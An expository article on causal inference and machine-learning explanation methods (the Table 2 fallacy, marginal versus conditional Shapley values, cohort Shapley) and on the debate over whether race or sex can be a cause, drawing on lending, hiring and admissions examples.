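If an unmeasured factor affects both smoking and stroke, the estimate for HIV is still valid, because adjusting for smoking and age blocks the confounding this factor introduces. But the estimates for smoking and age are biased. The bias in the age estimate is easier to miss, and it arises because smoking is a collider between age and the unmeasured factor, and the model has to adjust for smoking to estimate the effect of HIV correctly.

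Medical models often include race, gender and income as variables to adjust for. Westreich and Greenland criticise a study of violence at work and the use of psychotropic drugs that listed results for gender, education and income alongside the result for violence. Even a perfect estimate of the effect of violence would not make the result for gender an estimate of gender's effect.

They suggest reporting only the variable that the model was built to study, or fitting a separate model for each variable of interest. In their example, the model for the total effect of smoking would leave out HIV, and the model for age would leave out both HIV and smoking. *Reflection on modern methods* likewise advises that estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model.

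*Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* considers a regression with three overlapping measures that stand in for class. Each coefficient represents only what is unique to its own measure, so none represents what the three share. If the shared part is the core of what people mean by class, treating the coefficients as the effects of class assumes that this core has no effect.

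The same mistake is possible with machine learning. Tennant argues in *Table 2 Fallacy* that it applies to every predictive model, however transparent, and that nobody should rank a model's features by importance. One of Tennant's examples is a news report that bald men had a higher risk of severe COVID-19. Older men are more likely to be bald and more likely to die of the disease, so the importance of baldness depends on whether the model includes age.

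In *Table 2 Fallacy in Descriptive Epidemiology*, Dharma, Fu and Chaiton (2023) propose importance scores as a remedy for the fallacy in research that aims only to describe which variables are most strongly associated with an outcome. They argue that a ranking avoids a table of odds ratios that readers will misinterpret as effects.

One study used four kinds of model to predict alcohol abuse from a survey of 1,414 LGBTQ+ people aged 16 to 29 in Ontario and Quebec. The random forest gave high importance scores to age, openness about sexuality and internalised homophobia, while the neural network gave them to cannabis use, cocaine use and suicidality. Adverse childhood experiences was the only variable in the top ten of both. Two regression-based models put sexual orientation among the most important predictors.

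Dharma and colleagues recommend comparing several models and warn against relying too heavily on machine learning for causal inference. This seems reasonable for finding questions to investigate. But an importance score, like a coefficient in Table 2, comes from a single model with a single set of inputs. A reader who sees "gay" ranked high among predictors of alcohol abuse can draw a false conclusion about gay people as easily as one who sees an odds ratio. The disagreement between the models is a useful warning, and Del Giudice notes that the problem is general, since models that predict equally well can suggest conflicting explanations.

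### Vowels's simulation

Vowels tested how much importance scores depend on the causal structure behind the data. In the first dataset, eight unrelated inputs had equal effects on the outcome, and every method correctly rated them about equally important.

In the second dataset, the one that produced the misleading random-forest scores described earlier, the eight inputs affected one another. Vowels generated A and C at random and calculated the rest as follows, adding random noise to each:

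- K = A
- X = C − 2A
- D = −2X
- Y = 2K − D
- F = 3X
- G = D
- H = 0.5Y

A is an ordinary variable here, not a social group. A one-unit increase in X, the input that looked unimportant despite its strong correlation with the outcome, raises Y by two units through D. Every input was strongly correlated with the outcome, with absolute correlations ranging from 0.59 for K to almost exactly 1 for H.

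Vowels fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network. The importance measures were the regression's coefficients, SHAP values for the forest and the network, and the forest's built-in scores for how much each input improves the trees' splits. Vowels then removed inputs step by step and refitted the models.

| Inputs removed | Most important in the regression and the neural network | Most important in the random forest |
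|---|---|---|
| None | K, D and H | H |
| H | K and D | C and D |
| H and D | X and G | G |
| H, D and G | X and K | No predictable pattern |

X was unimportant in every model when the inputs included D, which mediates X's effect on Y. When Vowels removed D, X became one of the most important inputs in the regression and the neural network, although its effect on Y had not changed. Someone who knew the causal graph could have predicted this, but the random forest's scores were hard to predict even with the graph.

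The regression and network results follow from the mathematics, so they should hold well beyond this example. The random forest result is weaker evidence because it comes from one artificial dataset and a forest with default settings. H is also an extreme case because it is almost a copy of the outcome. A careful analyst would probably have noticed and removed it.

### Two alternatives and their limits

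Vowels recommends two other tools for researchers who want to find out which variables matter. One is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

The sum over all pairs of values is zero when the two variables are independent and positive otherwise, whatever the shape of their relationship. Because it uses only one input at a time, a mediator or a collider among the other inputs cannot distort it. It would have flagged X in the simulation.

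However, mutual information needs a lot of data to estimate accurately, and it measures only association, so it would flag hearing loss in the insurer's records. It can also miss variables that matter only in combination, as Martin and Haufe point out about one-at-a-time measures in general. Raskutti and colleagues give a formal example that can be adapted to an office. Suppose half of a company's workers speak French and half speak English. Half of each group work in French-speaking offices and the rest in English-speaking ones, and workers struggle exactly when their language differs from that of their office. Language then has zero mutual information with struggling because half of each group struggles, even though the language mismatch explains every case.

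The other tool is causal discovery, a family of methods that try to recover the causal graph from data. Some test which variables become related or unrelated when others are held fixed. If two unrelated variables become related once a third is held fixed, the third is probably a collider. Vowels applied one such method, the PC algorithm, to the second dataset. It recovered most of the links but left some without a direction, and it connected F to A instead of X.

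The number of possible graphs grows extremely fast as researchers add variables. The results of the PC algorithm also depend on how strict its tests are. Other methods score whole graphs by how well they fit the data, but rescaling the variables can change the results. Unmeasured confounders, which are common in data about people, cause further errors.

Tests of this kind also cannot distinguish the insurer's case from the bank's. In the insurer's case, foundry work causes both hearing loss and lung damage. In the bank's, group membership leads to unemployment, which leads to missed payments. Both graphs predict that the group and the outcome will be related overall and unrelated once the third variable is held fixed. Some newer methods can determine more of the causal directions by assuming more about the data. Otherwise, telling the two cases apart requires already knowing that foundry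 work damages hearing, or that employers are turning people away.

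## What a Shapley value for race or gender measures

Adding or removing a column produces a new model, so it makes sense that the attributions change. But the Shapley value for race can also change when the model, the borrower and the columns stay the same, because it depends on the value function. A fitted model can't run with blanks, so an analyst has to choose how to fill in the unknown inputs, and that choice determines the value function.

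*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) explains why a single model can have many Shapley values. Shapley proved that only one way of dividing a payoff meets a short list of reasonable conditions, but his proof takes the payoff of every group of players as given. When the players are a model's features, those payoffs depend on the rule for filling in the values of features left out of the group, and the mathematics does not settle which rule to use.

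### Two ways to fill in a blank

Let f be the model, x the borrower's inputs, S the known inputs and R the rest. The marginal value function fills in R with values from everyone in the records, whatever the known inputs are:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

The conditional value function uses only people who match the borrower on the known inputs:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

Suppose the only known input is that a borrower is a woman, and her income is left blank. The marginal version averages the model's output over the incomes of all borrowers, while the conditional version averages it over the incomes of female borrowers. The two versions agree when the inputs are independent, which is rare for data about people. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational".

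### One applicant, two answers

A lender scores loan applicants with the model

f = 0.2 + 0.5M

where M is 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one. The model does not use the applicant's group, A. Half of the applicants are in group A = 1. The probability of a high income is 0.8 for applicants with A = 0 and 0.4 for applicants with A = 1, so 60 percent of all applicants have a high income and the mean score is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5.

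Take an applicant with A = 1 and M = 0. The score is 0.2, so the attributions must add up to 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The value functions give these outputs:

| Known inputs | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| M only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A and M | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The columns differ only when A is known and income M is not. In that case, the marginal version averages over the incomes of all applicants, which gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. The conditional version averages only over the incomes of applicants with A = 1, which gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

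Each Shapley value is the average over the two possible orders. In the marginal version:

- φ_A = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(0.2 − 0.2) = 0
- φ_M = ½(0.2 − 0.5) + ½(0.2 − 0.5) = −0.30

In the conditional version:

- φ_A = ½(0.4 − 0.5) + ½(0.2 − 0.2) = −0.05
- φ_M = ½(0.2 − 0.5) + ½(0.2 − 0.4) = −0.25

The model has no term for the group, but a reader who sees −0.05 could conclude that it penalises people for belonging to group A = 1. Members of the group have an average score of 0.4, compared with 0.6 for other applicants, so a reader would be wrong to conclude from a value of 0 that the group has nothing to do with the scores.

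The conditional version gives −0.05 to everyone with A = 1, including those with high incomes, and +0.05 to everyone with A = 0. The 0.1 difference is half the gap between the groups' average scores. The other half goes to income, because A adds information only when it comes before M.

The marginal version attributes the whole gap to income. The attribution for M averages −0.10 in group A = 1 and +0.10 in group A = 0, so a reader who looks only at the bar for A would miss the gap. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, bases an audit on this, testing whether a second model can predict people's group from their attributions.

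### What the software computes

A chart labelled "SHAP values" may show either version. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with the conditional value function. But conditional averages are hard to estimate, so their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, draws the missing inputs as if they were unrelated to the known ones, and in practice computes the marginal version.

TreeSHAP, a faster algorithm for models made of decision trees, has one mode for each version. Its conditional mode relies on information stored in the trees, so it can't give credit to an input that the trees don't use. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out this limit in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. For the lender's model, this mode would give A a value of zero, even though the name "conditional" suggests −0.05.

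Recent papers still describe SHAP differently. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, define it with the conditional formula. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes filling in missing inputs from a background dataset, and says that high values for race or age indicate that these features play a substantial role in the decision. That interpretation is reasonable for the marginal version as long as the model behaves sensibly on the filled-in data, but it is wrong for the conditional version, which can give a high value to an input the model ignores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that every paper reporting Shapley values name the version it used.

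### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is correct and the conditional one is a conceptual mistake. On this view, estimating conditional averages more accurately makes SHAP worse. In their main example, two inputs are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs the first. When both inputs are 1, the conditional version gives each of them ¼, although the model ignores the second. The marginal version gives ½ to the first and 0 to the second.

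Other researchers prefer the conditional version. Aas, Jullum and Løland objected that the marginal version tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, which can produce implausibly large attributions for strongly correlated inputs. *shapr* (2025), a software package for computing conditional Shapley values, also warns that the marginal version can mislead when inputs are highly dependent.

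*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that the choice depends on what the user wants to know. A rejected loan applicant wants to know how the bank's model works, so the attributions should be true to the model. A biologist searching for genes that affect a disease cares little about any one model, so the attributions should be true to the data.

They tested the loan case with a model of default fitted to records from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. Predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. This is expected, because the test changes a model's inputs and measures its output, which is close to what the marginal version calculates. A lower predicted risk also doesn't mean that an applicant has become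 more likely to repay.

For the biological case, the researchers took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional version recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal version because it shared credit with correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. But the marginal version also improved when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated inputs. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while one step of the conditional calculation took six hours.

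A Shapley value that is "true to the data" shares credit among correlated features, whether or not they cause the outcome. This is useful in genetics when a laboratory will go on to test each gene. With social data, the method shares credit between race and everything that correlates with it, and usually no experiment follows.

The conditional version can, however, reveal a connection that the marginal version leaves out. Chen and colleagues fitted a model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The conditional version gave credit to body mass index, although the model did not use it. They suggest this could help detect models that depend indirectly on a sensitive feature. In 2019, women appeared to receive lower credit limits than similar men on the Apple Card. Cickovic and Serafino (2026) note in *Explainability in machine learning* that gender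 was not an explicit input, so a marginal Shapley value for gender would have been zero whether or not the model treated women unfairly.

### Identical scores, different attributions

In a hypothetical, fully segregated city, everyone with A = 1 lives in postcode P = 1 and everyone else lives in P = 0. One lender uses the score 0.6 − 0.2A and another uses 0.6 − 0.2P. Both lenders give everyone with A = 1 a score of 0.4, and if the two groups are the same size, both have a mean score of 0.5.

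For those members, the marginal version gives the group −0.1 under the first model and 0 under the second. This correctly shows which column each lender uses, but it also makes the second lender appear not to discriminate, even though its postcode rule has the same effect as a racial one. The conditional version gives −0.05 to the group and −0.05 to the postcode under both models, so it can't distinguish a lender that uses race from one that uses a perfect proxy.

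*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) proves a related result. If each feature must have the same importance in the model as in the data whenever the model predicts perfectly, then the properties that define SHAP force every feature's importance in the data to be zero. The proof depends on duplicate features, such as height in centimetres and height in inches, which are equally informative about the world even though a model may use only one.

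Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. Under the conditional version, the result depends on which columns the analyst counts as players. Suppose the first lender, which scores only income, adds to the explanation a column C that always equals A. The model stays the same, but A now adds information only when it comes before both C and M, which happens in a third of the possible orders. Its attribution shrinks from −0.05 to about −0.033. C also receives about −0.033, and M receives about −0.233. A lender could therefore make race look less important by adding a near-copy of it to the explanation.

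The marginal version does not have this problem in the example, because neither A nor C affects the score. Kumar and colleagues object that it runs the model on unrealistic inputs.

### A causal effect on the model's output

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version in causal terms. If Y is the model's output, then

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The equation holds because intervening on some of the model's inputs leaves the others unchanged.

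Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true features from the values entered into the algorithm, and their causal claim concerns only the entered values. They explicitly rule out calling a marginal Shapley value for race "the causal effect of race". The intervention is like a clerk changing the entry in the race column and leaving the rest of the form alone. It does not change how teachers, employers or landlords have treated the applicant.

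Suppose that group A = 1 has lower incomes only because employers discriminate. If they stopped, the group's chance of a high income would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and its average score would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. Yet the marginal attribution for A would be zero before and after the change. The insurer's model of lung damage, in which hearing loss stood in for unrecorded foundry work, could lead to the opposite error. Changing the entry for hearing loss changes the model's prediction, even though hearing loss does not damage lungs.

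The conditional version does not identify causes in society either. It gives A the value −0.05 whether group membership lowers income through discrimination or a third factor affects both group membership and income. The value functions in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) can take this difference into account because they use a causal graph.

### Impossible people

The marginal version combines one person's values with another's, and some of the resulting combinations could not exist. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023) gives the examples of someone who graduated from high school before they were born and someone who lives in Idaho and Los Angeles at the same time. Other combinations are possible but very unlikely, such as a defendant with the lowest age and the most past arrests. A model that uses gender and past maternity leave would have to score men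 who had taken maternity leave several times.

The training data contain no such people, so they don't constrain the model's output for these cases. Two models could give the same output for every real applicant and still have different Shapley values because their outputs for imaginary applicants differ. Someone can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on KernelSHAP's artificial cases, so that the explanations look fair.

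In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a function of two features, with all the real data points on a ring. The output clearly varies with the first feature, yet that feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly zero at every point on the ring. They achieved this by choosing suitable outputs for points off the ring, where there are no data. A model could therefore use race even if race had a marginal SHAP value of zero for every real applicant.

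They propose including more of the artificial cases. An analyst shuffles each column separately, computes SHAP values for the shuffled rows and averages their absolute values. They prove that if this average is small, removing the feature has little effect on the model's output. This is a useful guarantee about the model, but it doesn't cover proxies. The income-scoring lender's model would pass the test for A and still produce a 0.2 gap between the groups.

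Other researchers try to keep the calculation close to real data. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues do this either by using a generative model to produce realistic values for the missing inputs or by learning the value function directly. They argue that unrealistic inputs can hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive attributes. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that keeps the marginal version's focus on the model but restricts the calculation to the region where data exist.

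### Cohort Shapley

Mase and colleagues avoid artificial people altogether. Their method, cohort Shapley, begins with everyone in the dataset and narrows the group to people who resemble the target person on the known inputs. The value function is the average prediction in the remaining group, or cohort:

v(S) = average of f(xᵢ) over all people i who are similar to the target on every input in S

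Suppose the income-scoring lender has 1,000 applicants in the proportions given earlier. For the applicant with A = 1 and M = 0, the cohorts are:

| Known inputs | People in the cohort | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| A only | 500 | 0.4 |
| M only | 400 | 0.2 |
| A and M | 300 | 0.2 |

These are the same averages as in the conditional version, so A again receives −0.05 and M receives −0.25. The two methods always match when every input is a category and the conditional averages come directly from the data. For a continuous input such as age, the analyst must decide who counts as similar. Mase and colleagues suggest dividing such inputs into a modest number of ranges, which they consider more transparent than using a second complex model to fill in the missing inputs. But the attributions then depend on where the analyst sets the boundaries.

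Cohort Shapley needs only a list of people and their predictions, so researchers can use it without access to the model. Mase and colleagues applied it to COMPAS scores for 5,278 Black and white defendants in Broward County. COMPAS is proprietary and did not use race as an input, yet race had a positive attribution for every Black defendant and a negative one for every white defendant.

The harmless-looking formula 0.2 + 0.5M also gives every member of a group an attribution with the same sign, so the pattern is less damning than it looks. The pattern shows that predictions differed between the racial groups in ways that the other recorded inputs did not fully account for, but not why they differed. Mase and colleagues cite research by Rudin and others that found no evidence that COMPAS scores depend on race except through age and criminal history.

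Mase and colleagues also calculated attributions for the prediction errors. On average, race contributed +0.054 for white defendants and −0.036 for Black defendants, where a positive number means that police rearrested people more often than predicted. These attributions are more informative about the fairness of the scores, but rearrest also depends on what police do, and Mase and colleagues say the data are probably inadequate for judging COMPAS itself.

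### LIME and permutation importance

LIME, another common attribution method, generates artificial cases near the target person, runs the model on them and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. For the income-scoring lender, LIME would give A a coefficient of zero, because the score does not change with A once M is known. LIME's results depend on how the analyst defines "near", and it can use impossible combinations, as marginal SHAP can.

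Permutation importance measures how much less accurate a model's predictions become when an analyst shuffles one column among all the people in the data. Shuffling A would leave the lender's scores unchanged, so A's importance would be zero. Because the method compares predictions with actual outcomes, it can also give a low value to a column that changes many people's scores without making them more accurate. A model could therefore treat racial groups differently even though race had a low permutation importance.

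Cickovic and Serafino, of the Bank of England, tested both methods alongside SHAP and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one input. They generated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, fitted four kinds of model and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the coefficients they had used to generate the data. They repeated this 500 times. With independent inputs, agreement was close to perfect. When the inputs were correlated, typically at only about 0.2, median agreement usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and some runs had negative agreement.

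The results give strong reason not to treat a ranking as a list of causes, but they are weaker evidence that the methods misdescribe the models. A model fitted to correlated inputs may rely on different inputs from those that generated the outcome, in which case an accurate explanation of the model would differ from the benchmark.

Changing the value function may not make the rankings more stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) extends a proof about unstable rankings to conditional SHAP and reports a simulation of two TreeSHAP modes with two correlated inputs. When the inputs' true effects differed by 0.10, their order flipped at a rate of 0.48 in one mode and 0.34 in the other. Both modes became stable at the same, larger difference in effects. The simulation tested the software's modes, not pure conditional SHAP. Still, if race and postcode had similar effects in a model, their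 order on a chart could depend largely on chance.

Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related inputs, such as those describing socioeconomic status, and reporting one attribution for each group. For the income-scoring lender, treating A and M as a single input would give the applicant an attribution of −0.30 under both value functions, with no separate attribution for A.

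## Whether race or gender can be a cause in a causal model

Attribution methods change the entry in a race column or compare people whose entries differ. A claim about the effect of race itself seems to require knowing what would have happened to the same person if they had been of another race, which is harder to find out. Statisticians, philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether that question makes sense.

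Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, argued that it does not. He defined the effect of a treatment t on a unit u, such as a pupil, as

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

Here Y_t(u) is the pupil's outcome with the treatment and Y_c(u) is the same pupil's outcome with an alternative, c. Nobody can observe both, because each pupil takes only one course at a time, so researchers compare groups of pupils. But Holland held that both outcomes must at least be possible. A pupil who took a new arithmetic course could have taken the usual one. In Holland's view, the same pupil could not have been of another race or gender, because a unit whose attributes change is no longer the same unit. He therefore held that race and gender, unlike schooling, cannot cause a test result.

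Holland applied this to three explanations of why a woman did well in an exam. "Because her teacher coached her" is causal, since the teacher could have left her alone. "Because she is a woman" means only that women did better than men. "Because she studied" is a hard case because studying is voluntary, and it is unclear how an experimenter could impose it.

Greiner recalls in *Causation and Manipulation* that Holland and the statistician Donald Rubin coined the motto "no causation without manipulation" for this position. The manipulation only has to be possible in principle. For example, no ethics board would let researchers force people to smoke, but it is clear what such an experiment would involve.

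Under Holland's rule, the bank manager could not say that being Black causes default. A rejected job applicant also could not say that being Black caused her rejection, unless she meant only a difference between groups. Most people who study discrimination want to be able to make the applicant's claim.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that the question is whether race can vary while a person's other properties stay the same, not Holland's worry about identity. If changing someone's race meant changing everything about them, there would be no difference between race causing an outcome and race merely being evidence for it. The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi imagined an experiment that edits a fetus's genes to change the future child's race, understood biologically. But this experiment is not relevant to a candidate who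 lost a job last week, because she is not asking whether she would have got it after a whole life as someone of another race, in which she might never have applied.

### What the résumé experiment changed

The standard example in this debate is a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, randomly giving half of them white-sounding names such as Emily Walsh and half African American-sounding names such as Jamal Jones.

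Applicants with white-sounding names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African American-sounding names needed to send about 15. The callback rate was therefore 50 percent higher for white-sounding names, a difference as large as the gain from eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised callbacks by nearly 30 percent for white-sounding names and by less for African American-sounding ones.

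The researchers changed the names of fictitious applicants, not anybody's race. They took names that were much more common in one racial group than the other on Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979, and asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African American on the certificates but did not strike many people that way. To check whether employers might be reacting to class, they used data on the education of mothers who chose each name, and found little relationship between social background and callbacks.

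Bertrand and Mullainathan describe the experiment as manipulating the perception of race, and add in a footnote that the effects are technically about how racial the names sound. Random assignment establishes that the names made a difference, but concluding that race did also requires an account of how a name is related to race. The philosophers and social scientists who accept the experiment disagree about what that account should be.

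### The modularity problem

Some critics think that no causal model can supply it. Mossé and colleagues, who reject this conclusion, set out the argument in four lines:

1. Someone suffers direct racial discrimination only if others treat her worse and her race causes this.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular.
3. Race is a social construct, so its effects are not modular.
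4. Therefore causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

The first premise is common in law and computer science. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, supports his account of discrimination with a court's statement in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*. The court said the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same (Phenomenal World, 2019). *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) objects that this treats race as skin colour alone.

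The second premise comes from modularity, the assumption in causal models that one variable can change without altering the mechanisms that govern the others. A model in which an object's colour causes its shade would violate this assumption. Turning a red wall blue also means replacing crimson or scarlet with some shade of blue, so there is no separate effect to measure.

Whether race resembles colour in this respect depends on the third premise and on which kind of constructionism is true. On a "thin" view, a person's race consists only in appearance and ancestry, although society gives these features their importance. On a "thick" view, race also consists partly in social facts. The philosopher Paul Taylor, for example, includes the conditions of employment, insurance and housing that go with a certain appearance and ancestry. If having a name like Jamal or a degree from Howard, a historically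 Black university, is part of what it is to be Black, a researcher cannot change race while holding these fixed, a problem that does not arise on the thin view.

On the thick view, people might change race by moving to another neighbourhood, which seems odd. Mossé and colleagues reply that so many attributes go into race that changing one is rarely enough. They add that the thin view does not easily account for people who pass as members of another race, or whom other countries classify differently.

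### Sex and the choice of department

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make the case for the critics with a famous example. In the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 percent of men who applied to its graduate schools and 35 percent of women. Within departments the gap vanished, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Pearl represents this with a graph in which sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department. As equations, with S for sex, D for department and A for admission, the graph becomes

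D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

To find one kind of direct effect, a researcher imagines making everybody apply to mathematics, and compares admissions when all the forms are marked "male" with admissions when they are all marked "female". Making everybody apply to mathematics replaces the first equation with D = mathematics. Modularity is the assumption that this replacement leaves the second equation, g, unchanged.

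Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society is that people regard mathematics as a male subject. If women applied to mathematics as often as men, both "woman" and "mathematics" would mean something different to an admissions committee, which might then treat applicants differently. They conclude that department choice is part of sex as a social category, whereas the causal graph shows it as an effect of sex.

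They compare this to being Catholic. Belief in the resurrection, Sunday Mass and the authority of the pope together make Catholicism the religion it is, rather than causing it or being caused by it. A cause comes before its effect, as when a thrown rock breaks a window, but a constitutive relation holds at a single moment, as when two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule. Removing one of the hydrogen atoms would not show how water behaves without it, because what remains is no longer water.

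Their other argument is moral. If an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them, this is unfair, but it is not discrimination in the sense that concerns the law, because earlobes have no wider social significance. Rejecting them would be more serious if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and into the humanities. A graph that separates sex from its social "effects" therefore removes what makes sex discrimination wrong.

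Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that a court cannot detect discrimination by finding a causal effect alone, because "discrimination" both describes an action and condemns it. The court also needs an account of what a category such as race is and a moral theory of how institutions should treat its members.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann concede that a single feature is easy to change for one person. For example, a researcher can tell an employer that a candidate is Catholic but never goes to Mass. They reply that individual cases matter to researchers only as evidence about the category. This reply is reasonable if the question is why women are rare in mathematics. It is less convincing for one applicant who wants to know why a committee rejected her, because altering the sex on one form does not change which subjects people regard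 as male.

### "If Nora had not been Latina"

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, extend the criticism to explainable AI. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led a model to give a different output. In their example, a system denies a mortgage to Nora, who earns $40,000. One explanation is that she would have received the loan if she had earned $60,000, and another is that she would have received it if she had not been Latina.

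Kasirzadeh and Smart first ask what the second explanation changes. Anyone who offers it needs a view of what being Latina is. Sceptics about race think there is nothing to change. In Kasirzadeh and Smart's view, constructivists keep the concept to fight injustice, and it is doubtful that they can vary it separately from that purpose. The remaining view is that race is a biological trait, which most scholars reject. This step is rather hasty, since several of the accounts below combine social construction with counterfactuals.

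Their second objection, that similarity between possible worlds is vague, is harder to answer. On the best-known philosophical theory, "if Nora had not been Latina, she would have received the loan" is true if she receives it in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which she is not Latina. Suppose the system approves everyone who earns at least $60,000 and nobody else. Even with the system's code unchanged, whether the explanation is true depends on which world counts as most similar. If Nora still earns $40,000 in that world, she doesn't get the loan and the explanation is false. If she never faced the discrimination that lowered her pay, she might earn $60,000, and the explanation could be true.

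Kasirzadeh and Smart give developers a list of questions to answer before offering such explanations, including what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and what they lose by turning it into a variable. They don't propose a ban. A developer can avoid many of these difficulties by making a more modest claim, such as "If the ethnicity field had held a different entry, the system would have approved the loan." The developer can make this claim without a theory of race and check it just by running the system again with that entry changed.

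### Perceived race

The simplest reply to Holland is to pick a cause that an experimenter can manipulate. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying perceptions of race or sex instead of the traits themselves. An employer who reads "Jamal" could have read "Greg", so the perception meets Holland's condition. The treatment happens when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race. Everything before that moment, such as the applicant's schooling, counts as background, and a researcher can adjust for it without removing part of the effect.

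This approach fits the résumé experiment well and has become predominant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of race. If researchers are right to equate the two, such studies could establish or discredit claims of discrimination in court.

One limitation of using perceived race is that it captures only some of the effects of race. Suppose earlier discrimination kept a candidate from gaining qualifications, and an employer then rejects her for lacking them. As Weinberger points out, this employer's perception of her race cannot explain why she lacks them, so a causal graph that includes the earlier discrimination still needs a variable for race. It is also unclear how to classify the case of a white applicant whom an employer mistakes for Black and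 rejects. The proposal treats this case like any other, but Weinberger doubts that it is racial discrimination in the same sense.

Mossé and colleagues add that replacing race with perceived race only moves the modularity problem from race to its perception. If race is partly made up of names and schooling, perceiving someone's race will be hard to separate from perceiving their name and schooling. They cite Hu's summary of evidence that once a name suggests a race, people also interpret the applicant's university, home town and work experience in racial terms.

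### A bundle of elements

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, break race into elements, some of which an experimenter can change. They describe two kinds of study that this permits. One measures how people respond to a racial cue, such as a name. The other measures the effect of an element within a single racial group whose members differ on it.

Neighbourhood might be such an element. Bertrand and Mullainathan also assigned addresses at random, and found that an address in a wealthier, better-educated or whiter area brought more callbacks. The benefit was no greater for African American-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. On the bundle view, the effects of name and address belong to two separate elements of race, and neither is "the" effect of race.

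This makes the claims modest and testable, but the account doesn't explain what makes something part of the bundle. Weinberger objects that it therefore cannot explain the design of the résumé experiment. The researchers deliberately chose names that would signal race to employers, which suggests that a name stands for race and is not a part of it.

Kohler-Hausmann raises a different difficulty, that an experiment might alter the bundle it is meant to measure. Mossé and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that floods a city with résumés from people called Jamal. Recruiters might then change their minds about how common the name is among Black people. A few thousand résumés are unlikely to have this effect, but a change in national policy might well alter the bundle.

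### Signals of race

Weinberger's own proposal keeps race and its signals apart. Let C be the category, S a signal of it and Y the outcome, with

C → S → Y

An ordinary intervention on S would cut its link with C, and an employer could not infer race from a name with no link to it. In a signal manipulation, the experimenter gives S the value it would have had if C had been different. The applicant's race stays the same, but the employer receives the information an applicant of another race would usually have sent. Any change in Y is then an effect of race through that signal.

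Some studies compare decisions made when a person's race is visible with decisions made when it is not. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. If Black drivers make up a larger share of stops in daylight, this is evidence that officers take race into account.

Weinberger argues that a social construct can be different from its signals. Original paintings, for example, are expensive because of social convention, and a researcher can test how originality affects price only by changing what buyers are told, since nobody can turn a forgery into an original. But being an original is still different from having a certificate. Weinberger acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because what makes a painting authentic is much clearer than what makes someone count as Black.

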